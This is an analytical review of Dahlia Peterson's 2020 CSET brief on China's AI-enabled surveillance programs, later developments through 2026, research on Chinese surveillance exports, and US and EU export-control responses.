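# "Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State" (Dahlia Peterson, CSET, 2020)

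## What the report argues about surveillance in China

*Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* is a policy brief by Dahlia Peterson on how the Chinese government uses artificial intelligence to watch its population and how the United States and its allies might respond. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, published it in October 2020. Peterson argues that the COVID-19 pandemic gave a repressive system a respectable purpose. At least 80 countries had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms when the brief was published, and she expected democracies to lose ground if they offered no model of their own.

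Facial recognition software measures features such as the shape of the nose and eyes and turns them into a numerical template. In verification, the software compares that template with one already stored, to confirm that people are who they claim to be. In identification, it compares the template with many others to find out who an unknown person is. Identification is much harder. A program that wrongly matches two pairs of faces in every thousand would seldom open a gate to the wrong person, but it would return about 2.8 million false matches if it searched 1.4 billion templates for one face.

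Predictive policing uses data to flag people or places for police attention before anyone reports a crime. A surveillance platform joins cameras, government databases and analysis software in a police command center. It can link a person filmed crossing a square to details the camera doesn't record, such as a name, a hotel booking and a history of complaints.

### The six programs

For decades after 1949, the Chinese state monitored people largely by hand, through their work units, household registers that tied them to a place, and secret political files. Those methods weakened once economic reform began in 1979. After the protests of 1989 and the arrival of the internet, the leadership wanted to watch a more mobile and vocal public more closely, and from the early 1990s technology began to replace the manual methods. Peterson describes six overlapping programs that came out of this change.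 The later ones reuse cameras and databases from the earlier ones.

The oldest of these projects is Golden Shield. China's national police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security, started it as a set of population databases, identity checks and internet controls. Peterson dates its launch to the early 2000s, while *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), a report for the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American foundation, dates it to 1998. State media reported that by 2006 the police had logged personal information on 96 percent of citizens. Linking such records to cameras took far longer. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) still described a network "attempting to link" the two.

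| Program | Start | Agency | Function | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield | 1998 or early 2000s | Ministry of Public Security | Population databases, identity tracking and internet censorship, with cameras in a second phase | Links between cameras and records still incomplete in 2017 |
| Safe Cities | 2003 | Ministries of Public Security and of Science and Technology | Disaster warnings, traffic and city management, public security | Unclear boundary with Skynet |
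| Skynet | 2005 | Ministries of Public Security and of Industry and Information Technology | Street cameras that feed command centers | Unknown share of cameras with facial recognition; poor images from older equipment |
| Sharp Eyes | 2015 | Nine bodies, among them the state planning commission and the police ministry | Rural cameras, with residents watching and reporting | Footage in separate systems; no standard method of analysis |
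| Police Cloud | 2015 | Ministry of Public Security, through provincial computing centers | Personal files that combine public and private records | Little data sharing between provinces, or between provinces and Beijing |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | No date in the brief | Xinjiang police | Automatic alerts about people whose behavior looks suspicious | Alerts about ordinary, lawful conduct |

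Unlike China's other surveillance programs, Sharp Eyes has residents do some of the watching. Its name comes from Mao Zedong's phrase "The people have sharp eyes", which, according to CSET's *Sharp Eyes Surveillance Program Expands Dramatically*, incited people to spy on neighbors and relatives during the Cultural Revolution. The program began in Linyi, a city in the eastern province of Shandong. *The Xeuliang Project*, an article by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, traces it to Pingyi County in 2013, where officials wanted to make up for a lack of rural surveillance. The 2015 national plan called for a video network that would be "omnipresent, fully networked, always working and fully controllable" by 2020. Peterson's account in the brief is based on her research on Linyi with Josh Rudolph for *Sharper Eyes*, a 2019 China Digital Times series.

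In Linyi, upgraded cable boxes let residents watch surveillance camera feeds on their televisions and use the remote control to report anything wrong. The police ministry's slogan was "Remote control in hand, safety in heart." Two other projects used phones. "Everyone is a Safety Officer" grew out of an app that sent residents video and public security information, while "Neighbors Help Each Other" formed groups of households that monitored and reported incidents.

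Little of this needs artificial intelligence. Planners blamed rural crime on a shortage of police and cameras, and Linyi residents helped fill the gap with unpaid labor. Some feared that surveillance could now reach directly into their homes. Peterson does not say how many households watched, how many reports they sent or what the police did with them, so Linyi is better evidence of the program's design than of its effect.

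Police Cloud compiles files on people by linking their government identity cards to camera footage, medical histories, supermarket memberships, delivery records, hotel stays, social media usernames and biometric data. Police use the files to track people's movements and relationships and, they say, to predict what people will do. The ministry singles out seven categories of "focus personnel". These include wanted persons and major criminals, but also people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances", people who "undermine stability", and petitioners, meaning citizens who take complaints about officials to higher authorities. The categories are broad enough for police to add almost anyone they regard as a threat.

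The Integrated Joint Operations Platform goes beyond keeping files on people by sending police alerts about whom to investigate. It operates in Xinjiang, the northwestern region where the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, live. The platform tracks phones, vehicles and identity cards and draws on cameras with facial recognition. Using WhatsApp, driving someone else's car or consuming "too much" electricity can trigger an alert. So can a phone that suddenly goes offline, according to Human Rights Watch's *Where Are Techno Democracies* (2022). Officers then question the person, and detention or prosecution may follow. Peterson connects the platform to the detention of between one and three million Turkic Muslims in nearly 1,200 camps. Where police can detain people because of an alert and face few checks, a mistaken alert does as much harm as a correct one.

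### Doubts about capability

Peterson is skeptical of official claims about Skynet. State media said it could scan the entire Chinese population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. She contrasts this with the account of a vice president of Megvii, one of China's leading facial recognition companies, who said that the technology could not run around the clock and would need a supercomputer to scan more than 1,000 faces at a time. The two statements may describe different tasks, since searching a stored database for one face takes less computing power than identifying thousands of faces in live video. Either way, Skynet was far from being able to watch everyone at once.

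Old cameras were another obstacle, since adding facial recognition to them tends to produce poor images or slow responses. Hikvision and Dahua, the two largest camera makers, said that deep learning, a method that learns patterns from large numbers of examples, was solving this. Both companies were already under US restrictions. Peterson cites Hikvision's own claim of a 38 percent rise in average accuracy.

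Much of the difficulty was administrative. Basic data were often incomplete or unreliable, and databases were incompatible. Officials complained of "data islands", but those in charge of merging the data had reasons to avoid the risk of doing so. Local purchasing probably made these problems worse. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* found that local governments do most of the buying, while the central government gave Sharp Eyes projects 3.1 billion renminbi between 2015 and the end of 2017.

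No one had a reliable count of cameras with facial recognition or of private cameras that fed police systems. Reliable counts are still lacking. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, puts the total at 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens, but gives no source.

### The pandemic argument and its outcome

The brief's claims about COVID-19 are its most time-bound. Some 700 million people in more than 200 cities used Alipay Health Code, an app from Ant Financial, the payments affiliate of the technology company Alibaba. Users entered their identity number, where they lived and who they had met, and the app gave them a color. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant seven days of quarantine and red meant fourteen. Analysis of the source code showed that the app shared data with the police ministry. Some apartment buildings combined the health code with facial recognition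 at the entrance and admitted only residents with a green code.

Ordinary facial recognition was failing on people who wore masks. SenseTime and Hanwang adapted their software to identify masked faces, while Potevio, a state-owned firm, offered a system that tracked people using pedestrian detection instead. Peterson notes that police could later use these tools on people who cover their faces to avoid identification.

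Peterson forecast that the surveillance technologies used against COVID-19 would "likely persist long after the pandemic". China had a record of deploying surveillance despite its effects on human rights, and it had no comprehensive privacy law. She also found no serious legal discussion of sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date. Local officials were planning to expand the technologies' use. Hangzhou, for example, was considering a personal health index from zero to 100, on which drinking wine or sleeping too little could lower a person's score. However, in February 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued a notice barring the use of epidemic data for other purposes.

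Officials in at least one city ignored that limit. In June 2022, health codes turned red for customers of rural banks in Henan province who had lost access to their savings and were travelling, or planning to travel, to Zhengzhou to protest. The city's disciplinary authorities later counted 1,317 affected depositors and punished five officials. In December 2022, after protests in many cities against lockdowns, the central government stopped requiring people to show the codes in most public places and shut down the national travel-history app used alongside them.

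Peterson was therefore right about abuse and mostly wrong about whether the best-known tool would survive. The permanent parts of the system, the cameras and police databases, remained. They had not stopped the protests, which Weber calls probably the largest against the government since 1989. He also cites a milder failure in 2024, when tens of thousands of students began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. Authorities had weeks to watch the trend grow but still banned it hastily once bicycles clogged the highway.

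### What the new laws changed for the police

In 2020 legal experts thought China might draft a general privacy law within five years. The Personal Information Protection Law came sooner, taking effect in November 2021. It covers both companies and state bodies, but state bodies don't need consent to process personal information when their legal duties require it, and they don't have to notify people if doing so would impede those duties. Private users of facial recognition have met resistance, including a successful lawsuit against a zoo, but Weber's NED report describes state surveillance as still "legally unconstrained".

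Rules specific to facial recognition followed on June 1, 2025. China Development Brief's *Security Management Measures Concerning the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* describes them as the country's first dedicated legal framework for the technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) requires an organization to have a specific purpose and sufficient need, and to assess the effect on privacy, before it processes faces. The organization may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity where another method would work, and it may not use facial recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public restrooms. Anyone who stores facial data on at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

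These are real limits on shops, landlords and apps, but the text is much looser for the police. Another law or administrative regulation can waive the duty to notify people and the rule that facial data must stay on the device. Other national regulations can override the ban on compulsory face scans. Cameras in public places must be "necessary to maintain public security", which is the purpose the police already claim for theirs. The measures don't require a warrant, an independent review or a public report. The police ministry and the internet regulator issued them jointly, and both enforce them.

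The final version was also milder than the 2023 draft. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025), a law firm's summary, attributes some of the changes to a wish to avoid restricting the technology too much. The rules do not apply to research or to the training of algorithms.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

The largest change since the brief is that police can bring together much more data. Hundreds of Chinese cities now have a "city brain", a platform that combines traffic cameras, energy meters and municipal records into a live model of the city on a command-center screen. Weber describes two shared systems that cross provincial borders. One covers about 109 million people in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei area, and the other covers 174 million in Shanghai and its two neighboring provinces. Together they cover a fifth of China's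 population. Peterson's "data islands", or unconnected data systems, have become fewer and larger, but police software often still fails to work with other systems in the same city, and information from Tibet passes through layers of officials before it reaches Beijing.

A platform built for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city in Hebei that hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics, shows in unusual detail what such merging produces. A cybersecurity researcher who uses the name NetAskari found a demonstration version open on the internet, with real people's data in it. Zheng (2026) reported in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, for the German broadcaster DW, that the system recorded the train carriage and seat in which a person arrived, added photographs from facial recognition gates at ski resorts, and drew graphs of who had met whom. It could also alert police when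 a journalist marked "trackable" entered the area. NetAskari's own account, *Sharp Eyes*, describes menus for "key personnel", fugitives and international students, and a file on the foreign journalists who were based in Beijing around 2021. The demonstration shows that the data exist in a form that software can combine, but not how often officers use these functions.

In the 2010s, China's camera network could look for a face or license plate only if someone already knew whom to look for. In May 2026 the Financial Times examined more than a dozen procurement documents and found local authorities adding software that interprets behavior and language, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. New Hikvision and Huawei cameras can raise an alert when a crowd forms or a car moves erratically, and an officer can search Hikvision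 footage by typing a description such as "a woman in a red hat." The push followed a 2024 directive from the minister of public security, issued after a series of violent attacks, many by people on no watch list. Orders can be small (one was for about 175 cameras), and early installations are concentrated in dense urban areas and around military and government buildings.

The gap between ambition and evidence is widest for systems meant to make predictions. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) collects patents for systems that forecast unrest. The Fujian Police Academy proposed one that would combine sound sensors, cameras and official reports to detect a gathering crowd. A university in Chongqing designed another that would rate petitioners as high risk if they have lacked steady work for over a year or stayed indoors for seven days or more. Many of the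 designs rely on reports from "grid workers", paid local staff who each monitor a small area, and so continue the practice of neighbors watching neighbors seen in Linyi. These patents are only proposals, and it is unknown how many of the systems police will deploy.

Some surveillance firms make especially doubtful claims about their products. In *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, Zhang (2026) reports that firms at a Beijing police exhibition advertised cameras they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Weber's NED report notes that experts generally consider emotion recognition unreliable.

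In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study from the research organization RAND, Jake Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that this pace reflects how Xi Jinping has centralized political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. AI gives the central leadership a way to get information without relying on local officials. Rinaldi and Mei call this a workaround and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities. Weber describes a hypothetical that goes much further, including software that punishes protesters without human involvement. The police robots he describes in Hangzhou can identify suspicious behavior but cannot arrest anyone.

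The technology has also reached Hong Kong, which the 2025 rules do not cover. Police there switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network on November 16, 2026. They told the state newspaper Global Times that officers would review every match and that the force would keep personal data for no more than six months (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

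### The twelve recommendations

Peterson ends with twelve recommendations in three groups of four. Under "Strengthen an Allied Approach", she asks the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor (DRL) to build a common strategy across US agencies and to host Track 1.5 dialogues. In these dialogues, officials acting in an unofficial capacity would meet outside experts to compare privacy laws and look for abuses in their own countries. Diplomats would pursue the same aims through formal channels.

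"Identify Actors and Apply Export Controls" covers closer cooperation with Europe on surveillance exports, a voluntary pledge for companies that sell facial analysis, and pressure on Western hardware suppliers to examine their customers. It also includes a repository of firms that contribute to abuses, as a resource for the Entity List. This is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods.

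The last group of recommendations is titled "Promote Technological Best Practices and Codify Reform". Peterson wants the United States to propose alternative facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body that adopts technical standards. She asks research agencies to fund privacy-preserving computer vision, which is image analysis that hides people's identities or avoids recording them, and to fund techniques that defeat cameras. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would test the results, and Congress would support organizations that oppose authoritarian uses of information technology.

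## Rival views of Chinese surveillance exports, and the evidence

The brief takes the spread and effects of Chinese surveillance exports as a premise. Peterson states in her summary that at least 80 countries have adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008, and that these sales let other governments run surveillance systems of their own. She gives no footnote for the figure, and no chapter examines the sales. Her recommendations still rely on this premise, because the United States would have less reason to design an alternative for other countries if few of them were buying Chinese systems or if the purchases changed little.

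*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, had given the same figure for the same period six months earlier. Peterson probably found the figure there, since she cites the paper when she explains what such a system does and thanks Greitens, a political scientist, for comments. Greitens and a research team searched corporate, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese. They counted only full surveillance platforms and excluded cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras.

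Other researchers had counted fewer countries, with 18 in a 2018 Freedom House report and 43 and 52 in two 2019 think tank studies. Huawei, the largest supplier, claimed more than 100 countries and regions but declined to give Greitens a list. She thought the true number was between the researchers' counts and Huawei's.

Greitens's total is cumulative and stops in 2019. It counts a platform in one business district the same as a national network, and it doesn't show whether the equipment works, whether the police still use it or whom they watch with it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still gave the number to a congressional commission in *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism* (2023). He didn't date it, and he cited a paper that Greitens had presented in 2019.

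### Why governments buy Chinese systems

American politicians have mostly attributed the trade to China's ambitions. Adam Schiff, then chair of the House intelligence committee, said at a 2019 hearing that the exports gave countries "the technological tools they need to emulate Beijing's model". In July 2020 the Democratic staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made a similar case in a report, *The New Big Brother*. Human Rights Watch's *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global* (2021) argues that Chinese systems carry the values of the Chinese state with them.

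Scharre's version is stronger than most because it rests on the spread of Chinese-style laws and norms, which he calls "social software" and considers more important than the hardware. China had held seminars on internet policy with officials from more than 30 countries, and restrictive media or cybersecurity laws followed Chinese engagement in Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. Zimbabwe agreed in 2018 to build a national facial recognition system with the Chinese company CloudWalk, and in 2021 it adopted a cybersecurity law that Scharre describes as modeled on China's. He also points to technical standards as a channel of influence.

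Venezuela is probably the best case for this view. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), the political scientists Carter and Carter recount how the Chinese company ZTE helped the government build a "fatherland card" that records voting behavior, party membership, personal finances and medical histories. A Venezuelan adviser who objected to the project said that what officials saw in China "changed everything". The government copied a method of control as well as buying equipment. The evidence from the other countries Scharre names is weaker because it rests on the order of events. A government already inclined to censor might attend a Chinese seminar and then pass a harsh law that it would have passed anyway.

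Greitens gives more weight to the buyers. Countries that matter strategically to China are more likely to adopt its platforms, but so are countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy has little to do with adoption. France and Germany had such projects, as did Uganda, Pakistan, Laos and Saudi Arabia. Often the buyer is a mayor, a provincial governor or a head of public safety who has promised less crime, more investment or more tourists before the next election. A closed Chinese system is quicker to set up than the open systems the United States prefers, even if it is harder to adapt later.

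Peterson's Philippine example involves both motives. During Xi Jinping's state visit in November 2018, the Philippine interior department agreed with Huawei and a Chinese construction firm to build a 12,000-camera network. It was meant to cut crime by 15 percent and improve police response times by 25 percent. The network would cost 20.31 billion pesos (nearly $400 million), of which a Chinese state bank was to lend 19.11 billion. Philippine legislators objected on privacy and security grounds, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would handle all the data.

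Steven Feldstein, a former deputy head of the State Department bureau to which Peterson assigns much of the work, disputes how much of the problem comes from China. *When it Comes to Digital Authoritarianism, China is a Challenge* (Feldstein, 2020) summarizes the index of AI surveillance he published in 2019 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He found that at least 75 of 176 countries used the technology, and that Chinese firms were the main suppliers in 24 of them. American, French, British, German, Spanish and Israeli firms were also important sellers. Saudi Arabia was buying from Huawei, but also from the British arms maker BAE, which supplied mass surveillance systems, and Japan's NEC, which sold it facial recognition cameras.

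Feldstein also argues that China's influence is outsized only in surveillance, not in other kinds of digital repression such as censorship, disinformation, hacking and internet shutdowns. In 2016 Privacy International, a campaign group, listed 528 companies as selling intrusion technology such as phone malware, and more than 87 percent of them were based in member states of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

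The practical disagreement between Scharre and Feldstein is about China's intent. If China has a plan to supply autocrats with surveillance technology, democracies need a strategy aimed at China. Feldstein sees limited signs of such a plan and thinks the sales are mostly opportunistic. In that case, export rules would have to bind democratic suppliers too, or buyers would switch vendors. Greitens thinks the argument about intent has distracted people from effects. In 2020 she called rigorous evidence on what these platforms did outside China "thin to nonexistent". The platforms might well both reduce crime and help a government persecute its opponents.

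### The brief among similar proposals

Peterson does not choose between these explanations. In her summary, she treats exports as an advantage for China but also asks the United States to learn why the Chinese model appeals to the countries that adopt it, which is Greitens's question. In a footnote, she cites Feldstein's finding that more than half of advanced democracies also use AI surveillance.

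The brief is one of many American papers on AI competition with China from 2019 and 2020. Much of CSET's work in those years dealt with computer chips and AI researchers and aimed to keep an American lead in capability. Peterson is concerned with rights and norms. A lead in chips would not satisfy her if American police tested facial recognition without legal oversight, and she wants the United States to begin by addressing the harm done by its own companies and institutions.

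Other papers made similar proposals. CSIS, another Washington think tank, called for "affirmative alternatives" to digital authoritarianism in *Promote and Build*, a brief published before the 2020 presidential election. The most similar paper is CNAS's *The Razor's Edge* (2020), published a month before Peterson's brief. Both start from the pandemic and propose using or imitating the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, to enlist other democracies. Both also recommend that federal research agencies fund technology that protects privacy.

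Peterson writes much more about the surveillance programs inside China, while CNAS concentrates on "swing states" such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, which it considers undecided. CNAS also asks Congress for a national data protection law, which is not among Peterson's twelve recommendations, and proposes a scorecard to help American companies judge the risk that a foreign government will misuse their products. Some of the similarity between the two can be traced to a November 2019 discussion at CNAS's Digital Freedom Forum, which Peterson credits for her idea of applying lessons from human trafficking and financial crime cases to companies that sell surveillance hardware.

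This shared background makes the brief's influence hard to judge. In December 2020, CNAS (2020) asked for privacy-preserving research funded through three of the bodies Peterson had named, but CNAS had called for such research before her brief appeared. There is little documented response to the brief. CSET records a citation in China Digital Times, which had earlier published Peterson's research on Sharp Eyes. Hoffman (2021), in *Double-Edged Sword*, a study of China's use of emerging technologies for the National Endowment for Democracy, thanks Peterson as a peer reviewer, and the two wrote together about sanctions in 2022. Specialists evidently valued her knowledge, but this doesn't show that the brief changed policy.

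### Who buys, and when

Better data on the trade appeared after the brief. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025 version), by Beraja, Kao and two other economists, started from the sources behind Feldstein's index and added deals found on company websites, in the news and through a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and people checked them. The resulting dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the exporter in 250 of the deals and the United States in 215.

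China was the largest exporter but accounted for only about 15 percent of the deals, which fits Feldstein's description of a market with many suppliers. The category is also broader than the platforms Greitens counted, since it includes sales to private firms. Prices are known for only about 5 percent of the deals, so a small contract usually counts as much as a large one.

China exports a lot overall, so a large number of surveillance deals might only reflect its size as an exporter. Beraja and colleagues therefore compare surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robots and genomic products. For each pair of countries, they check whether the two traded each technology at all, controlling for distance and the size of both economies. China's tendency to export surveillance AI rather than other frontier goods was 47 percentage points higher than that of other countries. Beraja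 and colleagues attribute part of this difference to demand within China, where police contracts give firms money and large amounts of video to train their software.

They compare buyers in the same way. Relative to its pattern in other frontier goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such difference. Chinese aid did not explain the result. Some American companies' decisions to stop selling to certain governments or police forces did not explain it either, since a similar but smaller difference appears in deals from before 2018.

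This seems to contradict Greitens, who found little correlation between regime type and adoption, but much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. In absolute terms, mature democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18 deals each against 8.5 for other countries. China's deals were split almost equally between the two groups. But autocracies and weak democracies bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI given how little other frontier technology they imported.

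The most suggestive result is that in autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in years when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing). Imports did not rise in the years before the unrest. Chinese arms sales followed the same pattern, but purchases of American surveillance AI and of other Chinese frontier goods did not. Mature democracies did not show the pattern either.

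The statistical support for this is modest. In the simplest version of the test, the estimate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it only just reaches that threshold with controls added. The measure of unrest is also loose, because it counts news reports of demands, disapproval and investigations as well as protests and violence. Even so, if buyers wanted the technology only for traffic and ordinary crime, it is hard to explain why the pattern does not appear in other goods.

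Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Mature democracies that did the same saw no such decline. Among the autocracies and weak democracies, only one of 21 heavier buyers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 lighter buyers. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the imports caused the decline. A frightened government may harass the opposition, order weapons and install cameras at the same time, so elections could get worse even if nobody switched the cameras on. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States during unrest show a similar but less certain decline, so the association is not unique to Chinese products. The study offers good evidence about why some governments buy surveillance AI, but its evidence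 about the effects is much weaker.

### What Huawei's transfers changed

Carter and Carter try to measure the effect of Huawei projects on repression, using a record of 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They measure repression with ratings from V-Dem, a research project in which experts assess each country's political life every year. The ratings cover how often a government filters political content or shuts down the internet, how closely it monitors social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for what they post.

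Carter and Carter use a method called generalized synthetic controls to estimate how digital repression would have changed in countries such as Uganda without Huawei transfers. They first identify trends in digital repression among countries that had no such transfers. They then use at least five years of data from before each recipient's transfer to measure how closely it followed those trends, and project its level of digital repression had the transfer not happened. The estimated effect is the difference between this projection and the country's actual record.

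The estimates for transfers worth at least $1 million, in points on V-Dem's scales, are as follows.

| Form of digital repression | Change in autocracies | Change in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| Social media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Arrests for online content | +0.21 | −0.18 |

All four increases in autocracies are statistically significant, and none of the changes in democracies is. Carter and Carter compare the effect in autocracies with the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, which is 2.2 points for filtering. They put the effect at 20 to 25 percent of the gap for filtering, shutdowns and monitoring, and at about 10 percent for arrests. Their figures for filtering alone give a slightly lower share, 13 to 22 percent depending on the size of the transfer. After ten years the effect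 on shutdowns reaches about 35 percent.

The difference between autocracies and democracies is clearest for shutdowns and arrests. It is less certain for monitoring, because the estimate for democracies is half that for autocracies and too imprecise to rule out an increase. Monitoring is also the form of repression closest to what Peterson describes.

The result on shutdowns is a problem for Feldstein, who saw no discernible Chinese role in them. Huawei's networks generally include devices that can inspect and block internet traffic. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, including at least 18 where they had been used for censorship. This equipment can make a shutdown easier even when a government decides on it without advice from Beijing.

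Carter and Carter tested several other explanations. Chinese aid and weapons did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that V-Dem's experts assumed more repression wherever China was active. General growth in internet access did not have the same effect either. It is harder to rule out that governments decided to tighten control and turned to Huawei as part of the same plan, as the timing found by Beraja and colleagues would suggest. Carter and Carter control for protests, repression and coup attempts, but statistical controls cannot account for a decision that left no public trace.

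Communications projects make up 90 percent of the money in Carter and Carter's data, and the largest transfer was a $300 million credit to Indonesia's state telephone company. The data do not separate police platforms from ordinary networks, and they end in 2017, before many of the facial recognition systems that worried Peterson. Carter and Carter think that police platforms are almost certainly more likely than training for students to assist repression, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it.

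Individual cases help show how these exports can aid repression. In Uganda, police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who became the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. At their request, Huawei engineers helped them read his encrypted messages and track his location, even though the country's constitution formally protected privacy. In 2019 the security forces bought a $126 million facial recognition system from Huawei.

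In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei transfers, prosecutors raided President Carlos Alvarado's offices after it emerged that he had set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from across the government. Senior officials resigned and Alvarado disbanded the unit. The case involved the abuse of government data, not of Huawei's equipment, but it shows the kind of check that Uganda lacked.

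Elections alone did not provide that check in Zambia. Under Edward Lungu, the elected president, security forces used Huawei technology to intercept journalists' encrypted messages and locate the journalists for arrest. Carter and Carter found that democracies appeared safer when they had an active civil society, working courts and a free press. Where these were weak, elected governments were more likely to turn to shutdowns and social media monitoring than to filtering or arrests.

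## Whether export controls and blacklists restrain the trade

Peterson's export proposals target the companies that sell surveillance systems, while courts and a free press can restrain the governments that buy them. The United States had already been restricting Chinese surveillance firms for two years when she wrote, and it has added many more restrictions since. These restrictions cover different transactions, and much of the argument over whether they work comes from treating them as one policy.

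### What each restriction covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, runs the Entity List under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A committee of officials from several departments votes on whether to add a foreign organization. It can be listed for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, which include protecting human rights, according to *BIS Proposes Security Changes*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL. Anyone sending a listed organization goods, software or technology subject to US export rules then needs a license, which BIS can refuse. This also applies outside the United States, so a distributor in Singapore needs a license to pass on an American chip to a listed organization.

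In October 2019 BIS added 28 organizations to its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region and eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii.

A listing restricts what these companies can buy but doesn't stop anyone from buying their products, so American shops could legally go on selling Hikvision cameras after 2019. Other laws limit sales in the United States. A 2018 act barred federal agencies from buying the cameras. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic equipment before it goes on sale, keeps a "Covered List" of products it considers a security risk. Separate rules apply to American and European companies that might sell surveillance tools to abusive governments.

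| Restriction | Main example | Whom it binds | Effect on a Chinese firm's sale to a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what Chinese firms may buy | Entity List | Suppliers of US goods and technology | Parts may cost more or become hard to get |
| Limits on what Chinese firms may sell in the US | FCC Covered List | Importers and sellers in the US | Lost revenue and reputation |
| Limits on Western sales to abusive governments | EU dual-use regulation of 2021 | European exporters | None, or one competitor fewer |

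None of these measures directly prevents Hikvision from selling cameras to the police in Uganda or Ecuador. Sanctions under the Global Magnitsky Act, which freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it, would come closer. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, noted that Washington was considering such sanctions against Hikvision and that they would probably seriously damage its business worldwide. At the time, the Treasury had not used them against any surveillance company.

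### What became of the brief's proposals

Peterson wanted DRL to compare its export guidance with Europe's approach, which restricts surveillance exports on human rights grounds even where the goods have no military use. The guidance, which DRL published on September 30, 2020, advised American companies to consider what a product could do, check the human rights record of the government buying it, and write safeguards into the contract. Peterson and Hoffman call it thorough but note that it is nonbinding and that large Chinese orders are hard to turn down.

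The European Union made its approach binding in Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021 and covers dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need authorization for surveillance technology that is not on the EU's control list if national authorities warn them that a buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require authorization. However, the rule applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. That definition fits phone interception tools well but fits street cameras poorly. Whether it covers facial recognition software depends on the product.

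By mid-2022 the United States had started to coordinate on the problem with seven allied governments, and with the EU through a joint Trade and Technology Council. But Peterson and Hoffman were still urging the State Department to "dovetail" its approach with Europe's, so the proposal had been at best half carried out.

The nearest thing to a binding American equivalent came two years later, in July 2024, when BIS (2024) proposed two controls on facial recognition, along with restrictions on exports to foreign security agencies and on the help that Americans may give them. The facial recognition controls would have required a license for systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). The comment period closed that September. The rule was still a proposal in February 2026,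 and there is no sign that BIS has adopted it since. The controls were also unilateral, so a government refused an American system could have bought one from Japan, Israel or China, the problem Feldstein had raised.

Peterson wanted governments to urge their companies to sign the Safe Face Pledge, which set conditions on sales of facial analysis to governments and police. The pledge's website, Algorithmic Justice League's *Safe Face Pledge*, now describes it as inactive and records that its drafters closed the project in February 2021, four months after her brief appeared. Biometric Update's *Algorithmic Justice League calls on facial recognition companies to pledge ethics* names the first signatories in December 2018 as Robbie.AI, Yoti and Simprints. None of them was a major supplier of police surveillance, and a voluntary pledge was always likely to attract the firms with the least to give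 up.

No official repository of companies linked to abuses seems to have appeared since the brief, but private researchers have done similar work on abuses inside China. The trade publication IPVM spent months investigating Uniview, a large camera maker that was not included in the 2019 listings. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* documents hundreds of projects for Chinese security forces, some in Xinjiang and Tibet, and software for tracking Uyghurs. BIS added Uniview to the Entity List in December 2024. It is unclear whether IPVM's work prompted the decision, but Peterson imagined evidence reaching the list in roughly this way.

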